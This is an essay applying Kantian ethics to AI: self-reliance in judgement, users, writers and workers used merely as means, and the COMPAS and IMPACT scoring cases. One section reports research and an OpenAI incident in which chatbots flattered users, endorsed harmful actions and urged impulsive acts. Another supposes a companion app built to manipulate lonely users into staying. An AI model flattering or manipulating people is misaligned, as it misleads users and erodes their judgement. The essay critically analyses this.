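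### Can people release themselves from the duty?

Some philosophers deny that anyone can owe a duty to themselves. Marcus Singer set out the problem in 1959, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If I owe you something, you can release me from the obligation, as a lender can forgive a debt.
2. If I owe something to myself, I am the person who can release me.
3. An obligation that I can cancel whenever I like doesn't bind me.
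4. So I can't owe anything to myself.

If this is right, a student who hands her essay to ChatGPT has simply let herself off.

Aylsworth and Castro cite Paul Schofield's answer that a person can wrong her future self. A woman who smokes at twenty harms the woman she will be at sixty. Only the older woman could forgive the harm, and the younger one can't speak for her because she doesn't yet see things from the older woman's point of view. A student who lets her judgement weaken would be in the same position.

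Schofield's answer explains why the student can't cancel the duty today, but not how much she owes her future self. People often make choices for their future selves, such as having children or taking out a mortgage, and we don't usually think they need permission from someone who doesn't exist yet. The student's future self might be grateful if ChatGPT saved her enough time to keep a job and graduate without debt. Or she might have no complaint because she never developed the judgement that would show her what she missed. She could still have been wronged, but her satisfaction would make that harder to prove.

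Another reply is to reject the first step, since some claims may be impossible to waive. Many people think that nobody can validly sell herself into slavery. Kant says something similar in the essay on enlightenment about a church whose leaders swear to keep a creed unchanged for ever. He writes that such a contract would be void even if the highest authorities ratified it. On this view, the student's duty is to the humanity in her, which she can't sign away. This reply is closer to Kant than Schofield's, but it will persuade only people who already accept that a person's humanity has worth whether or not she cares about it.

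### Disrespect without lasting damage

Aylsworth and Castro mainly worry that students will fail to develop. Other Kantians think that some uses of AI are disrespectful in themselves, whatever happens to the user's abilities afterwards. Lanzing, Nys and Smits, in *Thinking for Yourself* (2026), start from the same duty to develop one's capacities but add Kant's prohibitions on degrading and stupefying oneself, for instance by drinking too much. They discuss people who use AI to write speeches, assess their own performance at work, or help decide whom to vote for, which causes to support and what to look for in a partner. They object primarily that these people express disrespect for their own reason and give AI an authority it hasn't earned, and only secondarily to any bad effects.

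Kant would say that a man who drinks himself senseless on Saturday has failed to respect himself, even if he thinks perfectly well on Monday. If deferring to a chatbot is like this, it would be wrong even if we had conclusive evidence that judgement survives heavy AI use.

But the comparison with drunkenness is loose, because drink takes away a person's ability to reason for the evening, while a man who asks a chatbot how to vote can reconsider a minute later. Perhaps he is more like someone who stays on the sofa than someone who gets drunk. Lanzing and colleagues also accept that sound use of AI may strengthen people's thinking, so they must be objecting to particular ways of using it. Letting a chatbot decide how to vote looks disrespectful in a way that asking it what each party has promised does not.

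In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025), van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen object instead to treating chatbots as equals. They build on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect. If someone is standing on your foot, Darwall points out, you can demand that he move without appealing to his sympathy or arguing that the world would be better if he did. He owes you compliance and probably an apology. People who can make such demands on each other, and must answer them, belong to a community of equals, and dignity is the standing of a full member of that community.

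The argument is that self-respect requires people to uphold their own standing, which includes not treating something without that standing as an equal. Chatbots lack it because they can't recognise anyone's demands or be sorry for ignoring them. But they say "I'm sorry" and "I think", so people slip into treating them as they would treat a person, and lower themselves by doing so.

Van der Rijt and colleagues consider four uses, which they expect to cause increasing unease:

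- **Information and routine tasks**, such as asking which philosopher woke from a "dogmatic slumber" or having a sentence corrected.
- **Customer service**, where a company may not disclose that the helper is a chatbot.
- **Advice**, for example on how to manage conflict in a family.
- **Companionship**, including chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner.

They think that several of these uses, though not necessarily all, involve a failure of self-respect. The clearest example is the helpdesk. A passenger with a complaint about a train asks for a human, and the chatbot replies that it understands but wonders why he doesn't try talking to it first. He seems to owe it an explanation, as he might a person whose help he had refused.

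The weak point in the objection is the step from treating a machine as an equal to lowering oneself. A woman who apologises to a shop mannequin she has bumped into has made a mistake, but she hasn't diminished her own standing. People thank their dogs without losing any dignity. The objection is more convincing when people have no choice, as with the passenger who must plead with software to reach someone who can hear his complaint. But then the train company is failing to respect him, and it seems unfair to say that he has failed to respect himself.

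This argument also conflicts with Rini's advice to treat chatbots as if they were autonomous. Van der Rijt and colleagues would expect following that advice to compromise people's self-respect. A user could perhaps satisfy both sides by demanding reasons from a chatbot to check its answer, without feeling that she owes it reasons in return.

Treating an AI as a person is also a separate issue from deferring to it. A man can chat with an AI companion every evening as though it were his closest friend and never take its advice, while a nurse can follow an unexplained risk score all day without treating the software as a person. So a company could meet the objection to humanlike chatbots by making its own sound less human, and its users might still defer to it as much as before.

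### Medical, political and personal questions

Aylsworth and Castro's test can apply well beyond essays. Its result depends on whether a question is about which ends to pursue or only how to achieve them, whether it offers a good and rare occasion to think, and whether the person has a good reason to let it pass.

Suppose a man of seventy has a slow-growing cancer and must choose between surgery and regular monitoring. He can take the survival rates and the likely side effects from a doctor, or from an AI with a good record in this area. He needs to judge the source, but he doesn't need to redo the research. The figures don't settle whether a small improvement in his chance of reaching eighty-five is worth a serious risk of incontinence. If he asks the AI what to do and follows its answer, he has handed over the part of the question that Fleischacker thinks belongs to the patient.

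But he may have a good reason to do so. If he is frightened and exhausted, the duty's latitude should cover him, because self-cultivation hardly seems the most important thing in his life that week. Kant's permission to postpone would also help if the choice can wait until he feels stronger. Monitoring is easier than surgery to accept provisionally on someone else's word, because he can still choose surgery later, and surgery can't be undone.

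Deferring to AI is harder to excuse in voting, because election dates are known in advance and a voter usually has weeks to think. She can ask a chatbot which party would raise the tax on her small business, as she might ask a well-informed friend. But whether lower taxes matter more to her than shorter hospital waiting lists is a question about ends, which she should answer herself. A long ballot may also include minor offices she knows nothing about, such as county surveyor, and an imperfect duty doesn't require her to study every one. She could leave those lines blank or follow a recommendation she has some reason to trust.

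Fleischacker stresses that Kant wanted people who think for themselves to test their judgements against other people's, because someone who never does so may drift into error without noticing. Discussion with a chatbot can provide some of this testing. But if a million voters test their opinions on the same chatbot, they all get much the same correction, so their agreement with each other afterwards is little evidence that they are right.

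Personal questions are often almost entirely about ends. A man who asks an AI what to look for in a partner could get useful information about what makes couples happy on average, but he is also asking what kind of life he wants, and he will have few better occasions to think about that. By Aylsworth and Castro's test, his question is a clearer case for thinking for oneself than any essay, because essays are only practice for decisions like his.

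## Treating people merely as means: users and workers

A man who asks a chatbot what to look for in a partner may have a duty to himself to think the question through. The company that runs the chatbot may earn more if he keeps coming back, and may train its next model on what he types. Whether the company wrongs him depends on the part of Kant's Formula of Humanity that forbids us to use other people merely as means. A novelist whose books helped train the model, or a delivery driver who takes his orders from software, could also complain of being used in this way.

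### What counts as using someone

A person can benefit from someone without using them, as when a runner enjoys a passing stranger's singing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on treating persons as means, the philosopher Samuel Kerstein starts from a simple definition, on which an agent uses someone if she intentionally does something to that person to achieve one of her ends. A passenger uses a bus driver to get across town, and a wife uses her husband if she lies to him to keep his birthday party a surprise. On this definition, a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that bystanders will die does not use the bystanders, because he doesn't intentionally do anything to them.

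The definition seems to cover too much. Suppose an usher at a concert sees a child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator aside to reach the child. She has intentionally done something to the spectator to achieve her end, but it sounds wrong to say that she used him. He was in her way, and she would have reached the child sooner if he had not been there.

Kerstein therefore adds the condition that the agent must intend the other person's presence or participation to contribute to the agent's end. The passenger needs the driver to drive, but the usher needs nothing from the spectator. This narrower definition still counts a doctor as using the patient whose life she saves, which the philosopher Derek Parfit found implausible. But using people is often innocent, so calling the doctor's treatment "use" doesn't imply that she did anything wrong.

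People can contribute through their reason, their emotions or their bodies. A tourist who asks for directions uses a stranger's knowledge. A politician may use voters' fear of crime to win support for more police. A surgeon may repair a patient's heart with a vein from the patient's leg. So a company could use its customers' loneliness as well as their money.

### Can the other person share the end?

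Most accounts of using someone *merely* as a means are modelled on Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a promise he won't keep. Kant says that the lender cannot "contain the end" of the borrower's action. This end must be the immediate one, getting money without paying it back, because the lender might share the borrower's further aims, such as curing cancer. Philosophers have understood "cannot" in three ways.

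On Thomas Hill's reading, the lender cannot logically share the borrower's end of keeping the money, because lending means expecting repayment. A lender who wanted the borrower to keep the money would be making a gift. This explains why the lying promise uses the lender merely as a means, but it may not explain why mugging does the same to its victim. A woman might be robbed at gunpoint of $100 by a man she had been planning to give it to but does not recognise. She could logically share his end of having her $100, although he is plainly using her merely as a means.

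On Christine Korsgaard's reading, we treat people merely as means when our behaviour prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to our ends. The borrower hides his plan, so the lender cannot decide whether to support it. One difficult case involves some young men hiking in the Rocky Mountains for the first time. Late in the afternoon, they have no water and don't know the way down. They spot a man they had seen parking near them and follow him to safety, staying out of sight because they are embarrassed. They have prevented him from choosing whether to help, yet few people would say that they wronged him. Lina Papadaki suggests that concealment matters only if the person had a right to make the choice. That clears the young men, but it means we must know what rights people have before we can tell whether someone is being used merely as a means.

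On the third reading, a person can't share an end if sharing it would be irrational for them. Kant held that anyone who pursues an end must take the necessary steps towards it or give it up. The lender needs his money back for rent, so he can't rationally want the borrower to keep it unless he gives up his own plans. The stranger on the mountain can rationally want the young men to get home, since that doesn't harm his own plans. But Kerstein's *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009) points out that, on this reading, even a tennis player who competes fairly to win a tournament would be using her opponent merely as a means, because the opponent wants to win it too.

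### Can the other person consent?

Onora O'Neill bases her test on consent instead. On her view, I use someone merely as a means if he cannot consent to what I do, and he can consent only if he could stop me by refusing. Suppose a repairman lies about what is wrong with a customer's fridge so that she will authorise expensive work. She signs the form, but she can't refuse to be deceived because she doesn't know he is lying. A mugger's victim knows what is happening, but refusing wouldn't stop the mugger. Korsgaard similarly writes that such acts "by their nature give their victims no opportunity to consent".

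A collapsed jogger can't refuse either, so a passer-by who resuscitates him would fail the test. If we amended the test to condemn only agents who themselves made the other person unable to consent, it would clear a man who assaults someone a stranger has drugged.

On Pauline Kleingeld's account, an agent uses another person merely as a means unless the agent, as a matter of principle, makes the use conditional on that person's genuine, actual consent. This again seems too strict about emergencies, and about trivial cases such as standing in a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of your eyes.

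*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* objects to all consent tests as readings of Kant, who thought that people can use themselves merely as means and could therefore agree to treatment that the rule forbids. The objection has some force even for people who don't care what Kant thought, because a servile person may consent to anything. Some philosophers reply that only rational consent counts, but they disagree about what is rational. Parfit's version counts benefits to strangers as reasons to agree, so it may imply that a man could rationally consent to being dropped in front of a train to save five others.

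### Kerstein's combined test

Kerstein's own condition combines the two ideas. An agent uses someone merely as a means if she can reasonably believe that the person can neither consent to the use nor share her end in it. Kerstein makes an exception for cases where the other person can't share the end only because he is using somebody merely as a means. Without this exception, a victim who escapes by pushing one mugger into another would be in the wrong.

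In the table, "yes" means that a test counts the agent as using the other person merely as a means.

| Case | Prevents a choice | Irrational to share the end | Cannot consent | Kerstein's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing on a lying promise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly following the hiker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Resuscitating the jogger | No | No | Yes | No |
| Beating a rival at tennis | No | Yes | No | No |
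| Lying to a sister-in-law to protect a surprise party | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The combined test works well here because the consent test and the third reading of end-sharing give wrong answers in different cases. The combined test also takes into account what the agent could reasonably believe. Kerstein imagines hailing a taxi whose driver is under hypnosis and can't turn down a fare. A passenger who has no reason to suspect this doesn't use the driver merely as a means.

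Kerstein's test can miss exploitation. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer, could stop it by refusing, and accepts. The test doesn't rule out the man's offer, although many people would condemn it. Kerstein presents the test only as a sufficient condition for using someone merely as a means, so a use that passes may still be wrong. On another approach, which the encyclopedia attributes to Melissa Fahmy, someone uses a person merely as a means if the use violates a duty owed to her. We can condemn the rich man on this approach, but only after we have settled what he owes the woman.

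### Does "merely" describe an attitude?

Taken literally, "merely as a means" seems to describe how we see someone. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista as nothing more than a tool for getting coffee, and would do anything to her if it suited him. He pays for his coffee because that happens to suit him. His attitude is terrible, but buying the coffee isn't wrong. If this is what the phrase means, we can treat someone merely as a means without acting wrongly.

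In *The Mere Means Objection*, Chappell (2023) uses this literal sense to defend utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever is best for everyone overall. A utilitarian who sacrifices one person to save five would still accept some cost to herself to spare that person, which nobody would do for a mere tool. So she doesn't regard him merely as a means, though her act may be wrong for other reasons.

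But the literal sense doesn't fit Kant's own example. The borrower might refuse to lie if the loss would bankrupt the lender, and he certainly wouldn't murder the lender's family. So he doesn't see the lender as a mere tool, yet he is Kant's clearest case of someone who uses another merely as a means. The choice between these senses matters for AI companies because nearly all of them could show some concern for their users, and on the literal reading that concern would be a complete defence. The tests of consent and shared ends depend on what a company does and conceals, so a company could fail them even if its staff were kind.

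Some philosophers accept a test of this sort but deny that the rule is absolute. They would say there is a strong moral reason not to use one person without asking, but that saving a million people from a nuclear explosion would outweigh it if there were no other way. Few decisions about chatbots have stakes that high, so the dispute rarely affects them.

### Who does the using?

Only people can be guilty of treating someone merely as a means, so the charge must fall on somebody other than the software. The candidates include the maker of the model, the business that deploys it, and the person who uses it.

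A company might build a companion app on another firm's language model and instruct the model to tell a lonely customer how much it will miss him whenever he tries to log off, because longer chats sell subscriptions. The company is then using his loneliness. If the firm that made the model knows nothing about him, he plays no part in its plans. If the firm learns what the app does and keeps supplying the model, it is closer to the pilot who foresees the harm to bystanders, and it may act wrongly without using the customer itself. But if it charges by the message and encourages such tricks because they produce more messages, it is using him too.

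A chatbot's user can also use other people. If a man has a chatbot write a moving request for a loan that he won't repay, he uses the lender merely as a means, just as Kant's borrower did with a promise he made up himself. It is less clear that he uses the people whose writing trained the chatbot, since he doesn't do anything to them. His position resembles that of the runner who enjoys the singing.

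A company's ends can also be hard to identify. Engineers choose a score for the model to maximise, and training favours whatever raises that score, so the model may learn to flatter people even if nobody at the company wanted that. The flattery alone doesn't show that the company is using people's vanity. To judge that, we have to look at what its staff decided, including which score to use, whether to release the model and what to do when they found out about the flattery.

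### How much do chatbots flatter people?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of material:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The models' average rate was higher by 48.
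- On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The paper's headline claim is that AI affirms users "49% more often" than people do. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it makes sense only as a gap in percentage points. It also overstates the comparison with people, since the paper gives no human rate for the harmful statements, one of the three sets. The result on the Reddit posts is striking even without this figure. The models tested included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, so the results don't measure how much the models of late 2026 flatter people.

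The researchers then tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot's flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

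People who received flattery were more sure that they were in the right, on average by about one point on a seven-point scale in the real conflicts and by two points in the first experiment. They were also less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, by 10% in the real conflicts and 28% in the first experiment. Among participants who wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

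Participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but they showed no detectable difference in how much its flattery influenced them. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the groups comes from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. The third experiment also doesn't show that flattery led people to false conclusions, since nobody knows who was at fault in their quarrels.

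The evidence of "dependence" is weaker still. People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions. An intention to return after one conversation might be the start of dependence, but people also intend to return to services they simply like. Cheng and colleagues' claim that people prefer the same replies that make them less willing to apologise is better supported, so a company that trains its model on users' ratings may be training it to flatter them.

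### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of how this can happen. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

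OpenAI trains its models by having them write replies, scoring the replies on several signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

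In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release even when users rated it well.

OpenAI's experience is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that training on a preference model would probably change little, because the amount of flattery depends on how a company weighs users' approval against its other signals. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, since users like it. But OpenAI withdrew a version that its test users had liked, so a company will sometimes act against that incentive, at least when the flattery is blatant. Milder flattery might never cause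 enough alarm to make a company act.

### Does a flattering chatbot use people merely as means?

OpenAI uses its customers whenever it trains on their ratings, because it needs their participation to pursue its own ends. That is no worse than a café asking customers which cake they preferred, so it is not enough to show that OpenAI treats them merely as means.

Suppose a company discovers that people return more often when its chatbot takes their side, so it keeps the chatbot that way. A woman asks the chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister. She wants an honest opinion, but the company plans to bring her back by telling her what she would like to hear. She can't share that end without giving up her own. Nor can she consent to it, because if she recognised the flattery, it wouldn't answer her question. Like the lying borrower, the company fails Kerstein's test.

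Flattery isn't always like this. A man who asks for a pep talk before an interview knows what he is getting and wants it. A harder case would be a woman who says she knows the chatbot flatters her about her quarrels and doesn't mind. The company would then pass the consent tests. A Kantian might still think she fails in a duty to herself, but that is a criticism of her rather than the company, unless the company set out to make her so compliant.

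If OpenAI's account is accurate, the April update doesn't fit Kant's example of the lying promise, because nobody planned to flatter people into returning and the company withdrew the update within days. It looks more like carelessness toward people the company had a duty to treat as ends, which is a fault even without deception. A company that now trains on users' approval without checking for flattery can't use the same excuse, because it can reasonably foresee the result.

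### What OpenAI's standards say about reliance

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In March 2026 OpenAI said the document gives outsiders something concrete to examine and question, and committed to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and what kinds of relationship with teenagers are appropriate. TechYes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* lists four principles for younger users, one of which is to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.

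These standards address several of the problems in the experiments on reliance. A model that is clear about its limits might have told people it didn't know what car Monica drives. One that challenges false premises might not agree with a frightened man that his family is persecuting him. But a standard doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that flattered people.

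The commitment on time spent also leaves open who decides whether an hour with the chatbot benefited the user, which matters to Kantians. If the company decides, it resembles a well-meaning guardian. It could come closer to treating users as ends by telling them plainly what it trains the model to achieve, so that those who don't share the aim can turn it down. Long-term satisfaction is an imperfect measure of benefit, because a user may be very satisfied with a chatbot that has agreed with him for ten years.

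### People whose writing trains a model

It is unclear whether a company that trains a model on a novel uses the novelist or only her book. On Kerstein's definition, the company uses her only if it does something to or with her and intends her participation to contribute to its goal. She participated by writing the novel, but she did that years earlier and for other reasons. Still, the tourist who asks for directions uses a stranger by drawing on what the stranger knows, and the company wants the novelist's prose because of her skills. If a man recorded the singer whom the runner heard and sold the recording, most people would say that he had used the singer, although the runner who merely listened had not.

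If training does use writers, the next question is whether it uses them merely as means. Technology and Society's *When Not to Use AI* reports that authors and artists are taking steps to keep their work out of training, and that OpenAI has said it couldn't create text-generating systems without free access to copyrighted material. A company that takes this position doesn't make its use of a work conditional on each author's agreement, so it fails Kleingeld's test. If the rule is absolute, necessity wouldn't excuse the company, just as a borrower can't defend a lying promise by pointing out that he couldn't have got the money honestly.

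Under the other tests, a company may use one writer merely as a means but not another, even if it treats both the same way. For example, it might train a model on the work of a retired cook who posts recipes online for people to use and a translator who lives on her fees. If neither knew about the training, neither could have refused. The cook can share the end of building a model that gives good recipes, but the translator can't share the end of building one that translates well enough to take her clients unless she gives up her livelihood. On Kerstein's test, the company uses the translator merely as a means but not the cook, provided that it could reasonably have foreseen this difference.

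The company might reply that it is competing with the translator as one tennis player competes with another, but tennis players agree to compete, and she never agreed to help train her competitor. A better defence is that she had no right to refuse. The young men on the mountain didn't wrong the hiker, because he had no claim to know who was walking behind him. Similarly, if everyone is free to learn from published work, perhaps she has no claim over who, or what, learns from hers. In the United States, the legal dispute is largely about "fair use", which permits some copying without permission, and some people have suggested abolishing copyright because it stands in the way of training. A court can decide what the law allows, but the moral right that Papadaki's amendment needs could be wider or narrower than the legal one.

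Letting writers opt out makes a company's use of their work easier to justify, because people who can stop a use by refusing are able to consent to it. Writers must learn of the opt-out before training begins, and so must chatbot users whose conversations become training data. If a company mentions the training only deep in its terms of service, and knows that hardly anyone reads them, it can't reasonably believe that everyone who clicked "accept" has agreed.

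### Workers who take orders from software

*The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to AI* (2026) distinguishes two ways of combining a person with a machine. A "centaur" is a person whom a machine assists, such as anyone who drives a car or uses autocomplete. A "reverse centaur" is a person who serves as the body for a machine that directs them. Its example is an Amazon delivery driver surrounded by AI cameras that deduct points if he looks in the wrong direction, monitor his mouth because he isn't allowed to sing, and report him to his boss if he misses his quota.

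Amazon and its customers use the driver, but the cameras don't. So far this is ordinary employment. If he knows about the monitoring and could leave, he can consent, and he can share the end of delivering parcels because it earns him a living. The arrangement doesn't clearly fail any of the main tests, although many people would find it degrading.

One explanation for the unease is exploitation. If the driver accepts the cameras because every other employer within reach uses them too, his consent is like that of the woman who sells herself to educate her children, though the stakes are lower. The same may be true of people who label disturbing images for AI companies at very low pay. They may know exactly what the work involves but have no better option. We then need an account of fair pay and conditions, which the idea of consent can't supply.

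The second is that the Formula requires us to treat people as ends, as well as to avoid merely using them. A driver whose employer allows him no discretion still has the capacity to set ends, but he can use very little of it at work. His employer could show him more respect by letting him choose his route, see the footage and contest the points he loses.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI have a different complaint. Mieth and Rosenthal, in *Blind Spots*, point out that someone can fail to treat a person as an end without using her. A man who ignores a person he could easily help doesn't use her, and neither does someone who removes a person who is in his way. An employer who replaces a bookkeeper with software stops using her. If he does so without notice or any thought for how she will manage, he treats her much as the usher treated the spectator, but without the usher's excuse that a child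 was falling.

Employers sometimes use their workers to develop systems that will replace them. Suppose a call centre tells its staff that it records their calls to improve customer service, when it is really training an AI system to do their jobs. The staff can't refuse a plan they don't know about, and most wouldn't share its aim. This is likely the closest the AI industry will come to Kant's lying promise. The company could avoid the charge of treating its staff merely as means by telling them the truth and negotiating.

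### The value of being useful

Sticker applies Kant's ban on mere use to AI in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, and argues that Kant can also explain why being a means is valuable. He thinks AI may endanger both workers' standing as ends and their chance to be useful on their own terms.

A Kantian can value being a means, because the Formula also asks us to further other people's ends, and we can hardly do that without being useful to them. A physiotherapist who helps a man walk again is a means to his recovery. She has also chosen his recovery as one of her own ends, so her usefulness expresses her humanity instead of diminishing it. If a machine did the job as well, the man would still walk and she would keep her skill and dignity, but she would lose one way of mattering to other people's plans.

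This helps to explain a loss that money may not make up for. A translator whose former clients now use software might receive a generous pension and still miss having someone depend on her work. She might find other ways to be useful, such as teaching or caring for a relative, and some people would prefer these. Others have spent thirty years becoming good at one thing and would not easily find another way to be useful.

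However, people who lose value aren't always wronged. A researcher who cures a disease makes its specialists redundant, but they can't complain that she should have left people ill. Nobody seems to have a right to remain needed. So Sticker's point supports a claim about what is at stake more clearly than an accusation against any particular employer. AI can also make people more useful, as when the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with its help.

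The point has more force when an employer can choose how to use AI. One call centre might have software handle routine password resets and leave its staff the customers who are upset or have unusual problems. Another might have software decide what to say to every customer and pay people to read it aloud. The second centre's staff are still useful, since customers may prefer a human voice, but they have no say in how they help anyone. If the two approaches cost about the same, the value of being useful on one's own terms is a good reason to choose the first.

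## What is owed to the person decided about

When Eric Loomis was sentenced in La Crosse, Wisconsin, the judge had a computer's estimate of his risk of reoffending in the file. Customers and workers usually have some dealings with the company that uses them, but Loomis had neither used an AI system nor helped to build one.

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped three more serious charges, but the judge could still take them into account.

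The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with earlier offenders. It rates, from one to ten, his risk of offending before trial, of offending again at all, and of offending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report contained a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nonetheless cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half.

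Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret, and that he had a right to an individual sentence. The judge replied that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the state's supreme court ruled against Loomis by seven votes to none. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine the sentence.

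Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, compare his case with that of schoolteachers in Washington DC. The city's schools introduced a scoring system called IMPACT to identify ineffective teachers. They dismissed teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% a year later. A large part of a teacher's score could come from a "value-added" measure, which uses pupils' annual test results to estimate how much the teacher contributed to their progress.

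### Wronged but not harmed

Rubel and colleagues think that the court wronged Loomis, even though they find it plausible that the score did him no harm. The judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and COMPAS appears to disadvantage black defendants, whereas Loomis is white.

People can wrong someone without leaving her worse off. A landlord wrongs his tenant if he lets himself into her flat while she is at work, even if he touches nothing and she never finds out, because he has ignored her authority over who comes in. Rubel and colleagues think that the court similarly failed to respect Loomis as a person who governs his own life, because it left him unable to understand how COMPAS had assessed him or to use that understanding in his defence.

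The claim that the score did no harm depends on the judge's word. He may be right, but he can't easily know what sentence he would have given without seeing the score, and people often underestimate how much advice has influenced them. Whether or not he is right, if Loomis has a complaint even when the score didn't change his sentence, making the score more accurate won't fully answer it.

### Terms that a person could not reasonably endorse

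A teacher can lose her job without anyone disrespecting her. Rubel and colleagues ask whether she could reasonably accept the terms of the decision as fair. They consider how reliable the system that evaluates her is, whether it measures things she is responsible for, and how much depends on the result.

IMPACT does badly on all three. In the city's poorest ward, where 88% of pupils came from low-income families, fewer teachers received the top rating than in the richest ward, where nearly a quarter of pupils did. A child who is hungry or homeless may do badly on a test however well her teacher teaches. One fourth-grade teacher impressed her evaluators so much that they asked to film her as an example to others, but her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average.

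The American Statistical Association warned that rankings from such measures are unstable and reported that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores. The measures are meant to isolate the teacher's share, so its small size alone doesn't discredit them. But a small share is hard to isolate, and an error can end a teacher's career.

Even a much better system could be unfair to many good teachers. Suppose that 100 of a city's 2,000 teachers are bad at their jobs, and that a system correctly classifies 95% of the bad teachers and 95% of the good ones. It flags 95 of the bad teachers, but also 95 of the 1,900 good ones. If the city dismisses everyone flagged, half of those dismissed will be good teachers.

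Rubel and colleagues would object less to the same scores if teachers received them privately as feedback, because the stakes would be low. They make a similar point about Loomis. Researchers associated with Northpointe put COMPAS's accuracy at about 68%, and its questionnaire asks about things a defendant can't help, such as how old he was when his parents separated and whether a parent ever went to prison. Loomis might accept such a tool for choosing a drug treatment programme, but not for deciding whether he goes to prison.

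Whether a person could reasonably endorse a system also depends on the alternative. A teacher who has quarrelled with her head teacher might prefer IMPACT to a system that lets the head choose whom to dismiss. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that teachers would gain little under IMPACT by ingratiating themselves with administrators. A fair test should therefore compare the system with whatever would replace it.

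### Denied information

People need information about important parts of their lives partly so that they can act on it. Houston's school district evaluated teachers with a formula that its supplier kept secret. The district refused to correct mistakes in individual scores because it would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which could have changed every other teacher's score. Rubel and colleagues report that a court upheld the teachers' complaint about the procedure because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

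Loomis had somewhat more information. Wisconsin's supreme court pointed out that he could check most of the data behind his score, since it came from his criminal record and his own answers. But he didn't know how COMPAS had turned that data into a rating. His expert witness testified that the trial court did not even know whether the program had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. If Loomis had known, he might have argued that the comparison was a bad one.

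Rubel and colleagues think that a defendant would have a claim to an explanation even if he could do nothing with it. They build on Thomas Hill's view that a well-meant lie can wrong someone because it prevents her from understanding her own situation. Withholding information can wrong her in the same way. We don't owe each other explanations of everything, but a state that locks a man up surely owes him its reasons. Publishing the formula might not be enough, because a list of numerical weights would mean little to most defendants.

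### Boundaries between persons

Tennessee required schools to evaluate teachers partly on test results. About half of the teachers taught subjects without a test, so the state gave them a score for their whole school. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. In 2013–14 their schools' scores fell from the best possible to the worst, while observers still rated their teaching as excellent. Wagner lost her bonus and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure.

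Rubel and colleagues call this "herding". They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's criticism that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons because it adds up everyone's interests as if they belonged to one individual. The school system similarly treated the whole school's performance as if it were Wagner's own.

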